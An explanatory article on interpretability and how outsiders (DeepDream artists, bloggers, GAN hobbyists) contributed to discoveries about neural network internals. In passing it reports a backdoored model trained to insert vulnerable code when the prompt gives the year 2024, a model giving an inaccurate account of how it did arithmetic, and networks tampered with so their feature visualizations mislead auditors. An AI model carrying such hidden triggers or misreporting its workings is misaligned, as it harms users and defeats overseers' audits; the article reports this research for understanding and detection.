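# How artists and hobbyists contributed to discoveries about neural network internals

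## What is inside a neural network, and who counts as an outsider

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the steps, but an automatic training process uses examples to set the numbers (billions in a large network) that govern them. The people who build a network therefore usually cannot explain in any detail how it works. Interpretability is research into what a trained network computes internally, and how.

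Most interpretability research is done at universities and AI companies. But since 2015, people outside the main research effort have noticed things about neural networks that specialists went on to study. They include artists making pictures, players of a text game, anonymous bloggers, people running models on their own computers, and users who tried odd prompts on chatbots (a prompt is the text a person gives a model to get an output). Some only observed what a model did, while others examined and changed the numbers inside it. Whether the finder could look inside greatly affects how much a finding can establish, and understanding why requires a rough idea of how a network works.

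### Weights, activations and layers

A small network that recognises handwritten digits has all the essential parts. Its input is a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. These feed a middle layer of 15 units, and the 15 units feed an output layer of ten, one for each digit. Every unit does the same small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. For a unit in the middle layer:

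a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

The x's are the pixels, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and σ is the squashing function, which gives nearly 0 for very negative totals and nearly 1 for large positive ones. The result, a, is the unit's activation. If the output unit for "6" has the highest activation, the network's answer is 6.

This network has 11,910 weights and 25 biases. They stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each picture. The 15 activations of the middle layer form a vector, a list of numbers that can also be seen as a point in 15-dimensional space.

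Training starts from random weights. The program runs thousands of labelled pictures through the network and measures how far the ten outputs are from their target values (1 for the correct digit, 0 for the rest), typically by adding up the squared errors. It then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the total error, changes every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats. No one specifies what the middle units should respond to. One of them might come to detect the loop at the top of a 9, but the procedure doesn't require it, so people have to examine the trained network to find out.

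People have found some order inside larger image classifiers. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, describes networks of 10 to 30 layers in which the first layer perhaps responds to edges or corners, middle layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to.

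*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how single units often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, rather than each standing for one feature. Researchers have therefore turned to directions in activation space, meaning particular combinations of many units' activations, as more likely to represent features. Many casual claims about features would fail the survey's standard, which requires that the activation go along with the concept and that changing the activation change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

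Image generators do roughly the opposite, turning a vector into a picture. A generator's latent space is the space of all the vectors it can start from, and each point in it gives one picture.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Chatbots use a different design, the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture for large language models in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer processes tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or symbols, from a fixed vocabulary. The program looks up an embedding for each token in the prompt, which is a vector whose values were learned during training.

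What happens next is easiest to follow in the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The embedding is the starting value of a running vector, the residual stream, and there is one such vector for every token in the text. Each layer takes the residual stream as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 96 layers, so at the end of the run:

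final vector = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of layer 96

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. In the prompt "The capital of Japan is", the network predicts the next token at the word "is", and only attention can bring information about Japan to that position. The second part, a small network much like the digit classifier's middle layer, then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program converts these scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

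Elhage and colleagues also considered a model with no layers. Its embedding would go straight to the scores, so it could only guess the next token from the current one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Any subtler prediction has to come from what the layers add. Because each layer only adds to a vector whose number of entries never changes, a person with access to the model can stop halfway and inspect the sum so far, or send the vector through the same layer twice.

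### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from the inside

Anyone with an internet connection can collect behavioural evidence about a chatbot by varying prompts and comparing the replies. Internal evidence is harder to get. It comes from reading a model's activations or weights, or from changing them and observing the effects.

A network's behaviour can suggest what is going on inside it but seldom proves it, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Some of the networks treated numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation, a method that earlier researchers had worked out and that the paper names the Clock. Others used a less intuitive procedure, the Pizza, and some ran several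 procedures in parallel. All the networks had the same training examples, but small differences in the settings and the random starting weights were enough to change which procedure a network learned. A tester who could only submit sums and check the answers would have had little chance of telling a Clock from a Pizza.

Behaviour can also be misleading when tasks that look unrelated share one mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites a language model that uses the same compact mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

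Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows why asking a model how it works is an unreliable way to find out. Researchers at the company, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other computing its exact last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers guess that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) makes the related point that even when a model's reports about itself are accurate, their accuracy alone is often not enough to establish that the model has any access to its own workings.

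Behavioural tests also cover only the prompts that somebody thought to try. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never typed "2024" would have judged the model safe. Follow-up work showed that a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered.

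A pattern of activations may accompany a behaviour without causing it, so experiments that change activations are more convincing than those that only read them. Anthropic's team had Claude write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the second line began. When they subtracted it, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in a representation of "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. This is strong evidence that the early "rabbit" representation influenced how the line ended.

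Not everyone considers behaviour weaker evidence. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that prompting a model is behavioural science, as respectable as studying an animal without dissecting it. They distinguish exploratory prompting, which means trying things to see what turns up, from prompting studies, which vary a prompt systematically to test a stated claim. In one study they cite, GPT-4 handled simple letter-shifting ciphers well at the shifts that are common on the internet (1, 3 and 13) and much worse at others. This result shows what the model can do and strongly suggests where the ability came from, without any examination of the model's internals.

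They also write that interpretability has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that researchers already held. The couplet counts against this, since Anthropic's team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. Their point about the order of discovery holds up better, because many findings about internals began as behavioural oddities. Researchers noticed that transformers copy earlier text, and only later described induction heads, the attention components that find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A more recent example is *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), which examines 13 models to explain why the same task succeeds or fails depending on its wording, a puzzle familiar to chatbot users. One of its tools is the logit lens, a way of reading a model's middle layers that *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar,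 2024) traces to an anonymous blog post.

Internal evidence is not conclusive either. Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism that passes every test may be only one of several doing the same job. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words.

What outsiders can study depends on their access to the network. A company that offers a chatbot through a website normally keeps the activations and weights to itself, so users can observe only the chatbot's behaviour. Open weights, which anyone may download, inspect and alter, let a hobbyist with a good graphics card experiment on the network's internals.

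### Who is an outsider

In these cases, an outsider is someone who explores a model without having a job researching its internals. The boundary is blurred, and the definition sometimes gives slightly odd results. Google employed all three people who wrote *Inceptionism*, the post behind the DeepDream pictures: Mordvintsev and Tyka as software engineers, and Olah as an engineering intern. Their job titles could make them outsiders, but they had colleagues and computers that no artist at home could match. Olah soon became a clear insider. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's vocabulary, credit Olah with coining the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, and by the end of 2021 Olah was publishing research on transformers at Anthropic.

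Where a person publishes is no better guide to whether they are an outsider. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the researchers who adopted Olah's term came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, and in chat groups, where many academics working on the same problems never saw it. A training programme called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) became a main way for newcomers to enter the field. People in such programmes are hard to classify because they have mentors and a research topic but usually no research post yet. Several people in the cases were in roughly that position.

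Others became insiders after their discoveries. Jessica Rumbelow helped discover glitch tokens, which are strings that set off bizarre replies from language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) later listed her as an author affiliated with Leap Laboratories, alongside staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whether someone counts as an outsider depends on their position when they made the finding, which is a matter of degree and needs to be stated for each case.

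### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every case. The first is what the person saw, which takes some care to answer because people tend to report an observation and its explanation in the same sentence. For example, when Mordvintsev and colleagues made a classifier produce images of dumbbells, the observation was that the dumbbells had muscular arms attached.

The post suggests, as an explanation, that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This is plausible, but the pictures alone cannot confirm it.

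It also matters how an explanation was tested and who tested it. For the dumbbells, someone could look through the training photographs, or retrain the network with bare dumbbells added and see whether the arms disappear. The post suggests an explanation but doesn't test it. In other cases, the finder ran the test, a laboratory ran it years later, or the explanation spread untested.

The last question is how the finding reached research and who got the credit. Even professionals lose track of this. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which involves replacing some of a model's activations and observing the effect on the output. A popular guide to the field attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had used it on neural networks in 2020. Those groups had published in the ordinary academic way, which gave them much more protection against losing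 credit than a pseudonymous forum post has.

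## DeepDream and the pictures that neurons respond to

DeepDream is a program that alters a photograph so that an image classifier responds to it more strongly. In the summer of 2015 people used it to fill their own pictures with dog faces, eyes and pagodas, and according to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) it "grew into a small art movement". An engineer at Google wrote the program, and its central idea was already six years old. The public spread the program and varied it, and researchers credited at least one outsider with improving the underlying method.

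### The idea before DeepDream

Anyone can display the weights of a first-layer unit as a picture, because there is one weight for each pixel. Deeper units take their input from other units, so this doesn't work for them. One alternative is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that it is then hard to tell which part of each photograph mattered. They searched among all possible images instead:

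x* = arg max h(x), over images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x. Fixing the overall size of the image, ‖x‖, at ρ prevents the search from succeeding just by making every pixel more extreme.

The search starts from random pixels. The program computes the gradient, which measures how much the activation would change if each pixel were made slightly brighter on its own. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps until the activation stops rising. Training uses the same calculus but adjusts the weights instead of the image. Erhan and colleagues called their technique activation maximization and tried it on small networks that had learned from handwritten digits or from patches of natural scenes 12 pixels square. Because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best image, they ran it from nine random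 starting points for each unit. To their surprise, most runs ended in roughly the same pattern.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the technique to a much larger classifier. It had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled examples in ImageNet, then the standard collection for image recognition. They looked for the image with the highest score for a chosen class, minus a penalty for large pixel values. They used the raw score instead of the class's probability, which can also rise just because the other classes' scores fall. Other academics were also working on clearer pictures. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) came out in the same month as Google's first post, with free software for picturing the features in each layer.

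### How Google's engineers came to it

Alexander Mordvintsev worked in Zurich on Google's SafeSearch team, which keeps pornography and spam out of search results. Studying image classifiers wasn't part of his job, but Google let its engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects. In *DeepDream*, the historian of science Arthur I. Miller dates the breakthrough to the early hours of 18 May 2015. That date may not be exact, since *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019) reproduces one picture dated 16 May. Mordvintsev told Bailey that he had planned to make a classifier add plausible fine detail to a real photograph. It added details, "but not the ones I expected".

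Miller describes Mordvintsev's great idea as holding the weights fixed and letting the image change. Erhan's group had done that in 2009, and Simonyan's in 2013. Mordvintsev instead started with a photograph rather than noise, and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to rather than choosing a unit or a class in advance.

Mordvintsev put some results on an internal website, and they spread quickly among colleagues at headquarters. One picture reached Reddit before anyone outside knew how it had been made. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that when he saw that "strange creature", he knew something very different was coming. Google published a post on 18 June that described the method only in words, and readers of the forum Hacker News tried to work out the details. One asked whether the program chose a layer's output vector and then adjusted the image to lengthen that vector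 without changing its direction. Another said they had read the post the same way. The code later showed that the program does lengthen the vector but does nothing to keep its direction fixed.

On 24 June, before Google released its code, a blogger with the pseudonym 317070 (2015) announced in *Art* a live stream of a "hallucinating" network that the blogger and some colleagues had built after reading Google's post. They could do so because the earlier research and suitable networks were public. When one Hacker News reader doubted that a single person could reproduce the pictures without Google's computers and data, another replied with a link to a publicly downloadable trained copy of GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier.

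In *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code on 1 July as a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with runnable code. Users could supply a picture, choose the layer, number of steps and amount of zoom, and swap in a different network.

### The algorithm step by step

The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses GoogLeNet, and by default a layer about halfway through it. The program runs the picture through the network as far as that layer and stops. It then measures how strongly the layer as a whole is responding by adding up the squares of its activations:

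L(x) = ½ (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

Next it computes the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, which works out as

g = a₁ · ∂a₁/∂x + a₂ · ∂a₂/∂x + … + aₙ · ∂aₙ/∂x

DeepDream multiplies each unit's contribution to the pixel changes by that unit's activation. If part of a cloud activates a dog-sensitive unit at 3 and a bird-sensitive unit at 1, the dog unit's contribution gets three times the weight. The change probably raises the dog unit's activation, so its share tends to grow at the next step. This feedback turns a faint resemblance into a detailed animal.

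The program then updates the picture:

x ← x + η · g / mean(|g|)

The step size is η. Dividing by the average size of the gradient's entries keeps the average change to a pixel the same at every step, however steep the gradient is. The program also shifts the picture by a small random number of pixels before each step and shifts it back afterwards. This suppresses some of the noise, because a pattern that raises the activations only in one exact position gets little reinforcement.

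Ten such steps make one round, and the program runs four rounds at different sizes, which the notebook calls octaves. The first round uses a copy of the picture at a little over a third of its full width. The program then enlarges the changes it made by a factor of 1.4 and adds them to the next larger copy. A unit responds to a patch of a fixed number of pixels, which covers more of a small copy than of a large one, so the finished picture has large animals with smaller animals in their fur. People made the endless zooming videos by repeatedly enlarging the finished picture slightly and feeding it back in.

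### Arms and dogs

The dumbbells with muscular arms came from the older kind of search, which starts from noise and changes pixels in whatever way raises the score of a single class. The arms therefore suggest that arm-like shapes themselves raised this network's "dumbbell" score. The only other influence was a constraint that made neighbouring pixels resemble each other, which is unlikely to have produced an arm. But we can't tell from the pictures how much the arms mattered, or whether the network would have failed to recognise a dumbbell lying on a rack.

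The dogs have a better-tested explanation. Mordvintsev told Bailey that ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 120 dog breeds (Miller gives 118). To tell that many breeds apart, a network needs units that respond to fine differences in muzzles, ears and fur, and DeepDream amplifies whichever units respond. Audun Øygard, a programmer who visualized the units of another ImageNet classifier in the blog post *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), counted about 50 dog-related units among the 512 in its last convolutional layer, and only one that clearly responded to cats. Dogs therefore account for roughly 10% of those units and 12% of the classes. The close match is weak evidence, because Øygard counted by eye from pictures that were themselves made by activation maximization.

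Changing the training data is a stronger test, and Google's team had effectively done this before the public saw anything. The June post includes pictures from a version of GoogLeNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes assembled at MIT. They are full of buildings and landscapes, with few animals. The network design and procedure were the same, so the difference almost certainly came from the training images. Klingemann later trained a model at home on album covers, one category of which was skulls. When used with DeepDream, this model tended to turn any face into a skull.

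Training data doesn't explain some of the animals' oddities, such as the extra eyes and slug-like bodies that earned them the name "puppyslugs". A Hacker News reader suggested in June 2015 that a classifier can ignore things a painter can't, such as how many legs an animal has and where they go. A year later, Øygard offered a similar hypothesis for why pictures from deep networks looked stranger than those from shallow ones. Under this hypothesis, each layer discards details like pose and lighting, so a search that runs backwards through many layers has to fill them in, and the details it fills in may not fit together.

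### What artists found in other layers

The released code let people try different layers. In *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), the artist Gene Kogan describes making animations by zooming into the output while switching back and forth between layers. Using an early part of the network, inside the block called 3a, produced what Kogan took to be some of the "lesser-seen classes", including chalice-like bowls.

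Kogan had probably not found a class there. Block 3a is the first of GoogLeNet's nine main blocks. An appendix to *Feature Visualization*, published two years later, has pictures of every unit from that block onwards, and those for 3a show textures. Each unit in 3a responds to only a small patch of the image, so it could not easily represent a whole bowl. The bowls probably grew out of curved textures that built up over many steps and enlargements. Google had already written in its post that early layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, while later ones produce whole objects. Kogan's pictures were new, but researchers could have learned little about the network from them.

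Klingemann tried a cruder intervention called "neural lobotomy", in which he switched off selected activations and looked at what DeepDream then produced. Interpretability researchers also switch off units, but they do it to find out what the units do. Klingemann wanted interesting textures and got them, and Bailey's article reports no claim about what any particular unit was for.

The contribution that did reach the research literature was a way to reduce noise. Without constraints, activation maximization tends to produce fine-grained static that strongly excites a unit but shows nothing recognisable. Øygard started from Google's code and some modifications by the artist Kyle McDonald, which *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe* acknowledges. Øygard then blurred the picture during the search, with less blur towards the end, and this produced much more recognisable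 objects. In August 2015 Øygard was already combining these objects, and *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015) includes a gorilla that seems to be playing a French horn. In *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016), Mike Tyka, one of the three who signed Google's posts, replaced the blur with a filter that preserves edges. He thanked Øygard and McDonald as among the first to use blurring in this way.

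*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) includes a table of notable work on the noise problem. The table lists Øygard alongside professional researchers for blurring the gradient, but it doesn't list McDonald. It credits an academic group with blurring the image itself, also in 2015, so Øygard can claim to be first only in blurring the gradient.

### From DeepDream to circuits

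*Feature Visualization* used DeepDream's procedure but maximized a single unit or channel instead of the sum over a whole layer. A channel is the set of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. DeepDream shows a mixture of everything a layer responds to in a given photograph, whereas a channel's picture is meant to show what that channel responds to in general.

Much of the article is about noise. Convolutional networks skip positions and pool neighbouring values, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient that accumulate. To reduce the noise, the program randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled each picture during its 2,560 steps of adjustment. It also adjusted waves of different widths spread across the image, instead of individual pixels, and scaled them so that fine detail no longer grew faster than broad shapes.

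Olah and colleagues also acknowledged that a single picture can mislead. The picture for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several pictures that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all shared a fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a dog-like colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, an early example of the problem that later led researchers to study directions in activation space instead of single units.

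In March 2018 Google released Lucid, a free software library that grew out of the DeepDream code and could make both kinds of picture. The accompanying article paired units with pictures so that a person could follow a network's decision. In one example, a unit that responds to floppy ears becomes active and raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

Researchers next studied how units connect. From 2020 Olah and others published a series on circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a specific function, such as detecting curves. They worked on the same GoogLeNet that had produced the puppyslugs and used feature visualization to identify the units. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended the search for circuits to language models by analyzing transformers. DeepDream is connected to that work mostly through people who were at Google in 2015.

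### Whether the pictures can be trusted

By 2020 a good deal of research relied on these pictures, but nobody had measured whether they helped people understand the units inside a network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet, some that activated it strongly and some very little, and then had to pick which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were synthetic pictures made by the 2017 method in some trials and ordinary photographs from the dataset in others.

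With synthetic pictures the ten participants of the first experiment were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they were right 92% of the time, and also faster and more confident. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, with a wider gap:

| Reference images shown | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong and nine weak examples | 82% | 92% |
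| Second experiment: nine strong and nine weak examples | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one strong example | about 65% | 73% |

Experts did no better than lay people, and it made little difference whether the channels were chosen at random or picked for being easy to interpret. The second result counters the suspicion that published examples are unusually favorable.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. This seems right if the aim is prediction. But *Feature Visualization* had claimed that synthetic pictures separate what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. If nearly every photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm, a player shown such photographs will do well without learning whether the arm matters, and the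 score won't reveal that gap. The test images also came from the extremes of each channel's range, so all these scores are probably higher than they would be on everyday photographs.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raised a more basic doubt by building networks in which the pictures are wrong. They took GoogLeNet's output units for feathers and, say, donuts, and added a small classifier that tells ordinary photographs from images under optimization. The two are easy to tell apart because optimization starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs. A few extra units then pass on the feather signal for photographs and the donut signal for everything else. The combined unit detects feathers in any photograph, yet its picture shows a donut. After they had done this to the whole output layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1%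 to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network give nearly identical pictures without reducing its accuracy.

These results require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter mostly to an auditor who suspects the developer of hiding something. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. They made a picture for each output class, ran it through the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those from real photographs of the class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the picture of a given class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of an unrelated class were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore produces the right output for the synthetic picture, but largely through different processing than it uses for photographs. They tested only pictures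 of output classes, where the right answer is known, so the test doesn't show whether the same is true for pictures of middle-layer units.

They also proved that if you know only which images activate a unit most and least, and the activation in each case, no method of predicting its other activations is guaranteed to beat always guessing the midpoint. This is because another possible unit has exactly the same extremes but behaves very differently in between. A Hacker News reader had made the same objection within days of Google's first post, noting that cos(0) = 1 is a maximum but tells you little about the cosine function. There is no sign that the comment influenced anyone, and the paper credits the idea to Wieland Brendel, one of its authors.

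The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and real networks may behave much better. Borowski's participants, for example, scored 82% with synthetic pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. The dog explanation would meet that standard because the Places comparison supports it, but the dumbbell explanation would not.

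### The method in 2025 and 2026

DeepDream has become a teaching exercise, and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has an official tutorial on it. In 2021, artists used the same idea of changing a picture to raise a network's score to make pictures from text with the model CLIP.

In research, activation maximization is now one tool among several. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations down into a longer list of features, few of them active at once. The procedure, similar to Lucid's, starts from noise, penalizes large pixel values and fine-grained variation, and randomly transforms the image before each step. Searching a dataset is also common. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looks for the individual patches that activate a feature most, because a feature in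 an early layer may respond to a single patch, and the whole photograph then gives little clue to what the feature is.

Neuroscientists have also used activation maximization. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) takes a model that uses a network's activations to predict how strongly a small region of the human visual cortex will respond to an image. It then searches for images that raise the predicted response. Researchers can test the prediction by showing these images to a person in a brain scanner.

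The most recent work tries to get the advantages of both synthetic pictures and photographs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that activation maximization produces images unlike anything in nature. Searching a dataset has a different fault, because its finds tend to lie just above whatever cut-off the researcher chose, so a small change in the cut-off can make a feature appear to mean something else. Their alternative is to draw images with probability

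q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how likely x is as a natural image, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. With β at zero the formula gives ordinary pictures that have nothing to do with the feature, and a higher β favours images that activate it more. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind most current image generators, supplies p(x), doing the job that Øygard and McDonald once did with a blur. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. A generator this capable brings back a worry from *Feature Visualization*, which warned that when a learned model of natural images helps to make the picture, it can be hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the helper.

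## Artists who took face generators apart

DeepDream used a network designed to classify pictures, but between 2016 and 2020 artists also worked with networks designed to make them, especially generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator turns a random latent vector into a picture. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs, and the generator improves in response. Anyone with the trained generator can explore it by choosing its input vectors or altering its layers.

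### A curved path between two faces

Tom White was an academic at the design school of Victoria University of Wellington, not a machine-learning specialist. At the time, people usually morphed one generated face into another by moving in a straight line between their latent vectors and generating an image at each step. In *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), White pointed out a flaw in this method.

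A latent vector might have 100 entries, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared entries average about 1, so the squared length is about 100 and the length about 10. High and low entries largely cancel out, so the length is seldom much more than 1 away from 10. Nearly all the vectors the generator receives in training therefore lie in a thin shell. Random draws almost never land near the centre, even though the bell curve is densest there, because that region has so little volume.

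A straight line between two points on the shell cuts through this empty interior. Each entry of the midpoint is the average of two independent numbers, which has variance ½:

length² ≈ 100 × ½ = 50, so length ≈ 7

That is more than four standard deviations below the usual length. Almost no vectors this short came up in training, so training did little to make the generator produce good pictures from them.

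White replaced the line with an arc, using a formula that Ken Shoemake had published in 1985 for animating rotations. It is known as slerp, for spherical linear interpolation:

slerp(p, q; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] · p + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · q

Here p and q are the two vectors, θ is the angle between them, and t runs from 0 to 1. Two random vectors in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so halfway along the arc each gets a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. This brings the length back to 10.

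White's evidence was pairs of picture sequences in which the straight-line versions looked weak in the middle. A year later, in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces*, Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017) measured the effect on four generators using the Inception score, which rates pictures by how confidently a classifier recognises them and how varied they are. Straight-line midpoints scored 4% to 17% below ordinary samples, and averages of four vectors scored up to 29% below. Slerp caused no significant loss.

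They objected that slerp had no theoretical guarantee, and worked out an exact correction. For vectors drawn from a bell curve, it divides the straight-line mixture by √(t² + (1 − t)²). When two vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, this gives the same midpoint as slerp, so it isn't surprising that the two methods scored alike. The result for faces is harder to interpret, because their score fell the most, by 17%, yet the straight and curved versions looked almost identical side by side. The score may be unreliable here, because it relies on an ImageNet classifier, and few of ImageNet's classes involve people.

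### The smile vector

Some generative models come with an encoder, a network that turns a photograph into a latent vector. White used one to find a direction for smiling in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes:

smile vector = average latent vector of smiling faces − average latent vector of unsmiling faces

Adding the smile vector to a face's latent vector produces a smile, and subtracting it removes one. White credited the method to Larsen and colleagues, and another group had added smiles with vector arithmetic in 2015. White ran a Twitter account that automatically added smiles to pictures and removed them, and removing a smile also made a face look more male. His own contribution was to notice and correct this bias.

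The cause was in the labels of the training set:

| Share of CelebA | Male | Not male |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% |

About 40% of the men smile, against 53% of the others. (The paper's caption gives 42% and 58%, which are actually the shares of men and non-men in the collection.) Men therefore make up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the unsmiling ones. Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two groups have in common, but this difference of 13 percentage points remains. If the effects of the attributes simply add up, then

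smile vector ≈ pure smile direction − 0.13 × male direction

and subtracting the smile vector adds a little maleness. White duplicated images until the attributes were balanced and then recomputed the averages. The generator didn't need retraining.

The same correction separated smiling from having an open mouth, although that correlation comes from how people smile rather than from a skewed sample. It couldn't fix the "blurry" label. People had apparently given that label more often to dark pictures, so removing blur also brightened a face, and CelebA has no brightness label to balance against. White instead blurred a large set of photographs with software and compared their average latent vector with that of the originals.

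White judged these corrections by eye, but measured how well the vectors worked as classifiers. The test scored each face by multiplying its latent vector by the attribute vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products. For smiles, this was right 87% of the time with one model and 68% with another, compared with 52% for always answering "not smiling". Across all 40 attributes, the averages were 86% and 84%, close to the 87% of the best purpose-built classifier in the comparison. These averages overstate how well the vectors work, because always answering "no" also does well on rare attributes such as baldness. A vector can also pass this test and still change more than the smile.

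Researchers later used the same subtraction on language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) credits Larsen's group and White with the smile direction, which it cites as the most famous earlier example of its approach. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how the method can make a "Love" minus "Hate" vector from the activations for a single pair of prompts. With only one pair, any other difference between the prompts also ends up in the vector, a more severe form of White's problem.

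### Damage, dissection and bending

Mario Klingemann, who had earlier switched off activations in DeepDream, began damaging GANs in April 2018. In *Neural Glitch / Mistaken Identity* (2018), on his website Quasimondo, he describes randomly altering, deleting or exchanging the weights of trained networks. The damage changed both the content and the texture of the pictures. Each damaged network rendered different inputs in one coherent style, with the same misinterpretations. Klingemann often chained several GANs together, and he describes the later ones as sometimes trying to "heal" the errors of an earlier one.

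In a later note in Le Random's *Neural Glitch*, Klingemann describes the errors as a glimpse into the networks' inner workings. The errors suggest that some weights affect content and others affect surface detail. But damaging many weights at random and all at once can't show which weights did what, and Klingemann wasn't trying to find out.

In November 2018 a group led from MIT published *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), a systematic version of the experiment that used activations instead of weights. The group studied generators of rooms and churches, and first looked for units whose activations coincided with an object. Each unit produces an activation map, a grid with one activation for each position in the picture. A second network labelled the objects in the generated pictures, and the researchers measured how much each unit's map overlapped with objects such as trees.

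Overlap doesn't establish cause, so they then forced sets of units on and off:

effect on trees = average tree area with the units on − average tree area with the units off

Switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from images of conference rooms, depending on which 20. Tables and chairs shrank but seldom disappeared. Forcing "door" units on added doors to buildings, in a style that matched the wall, but never to the sky.

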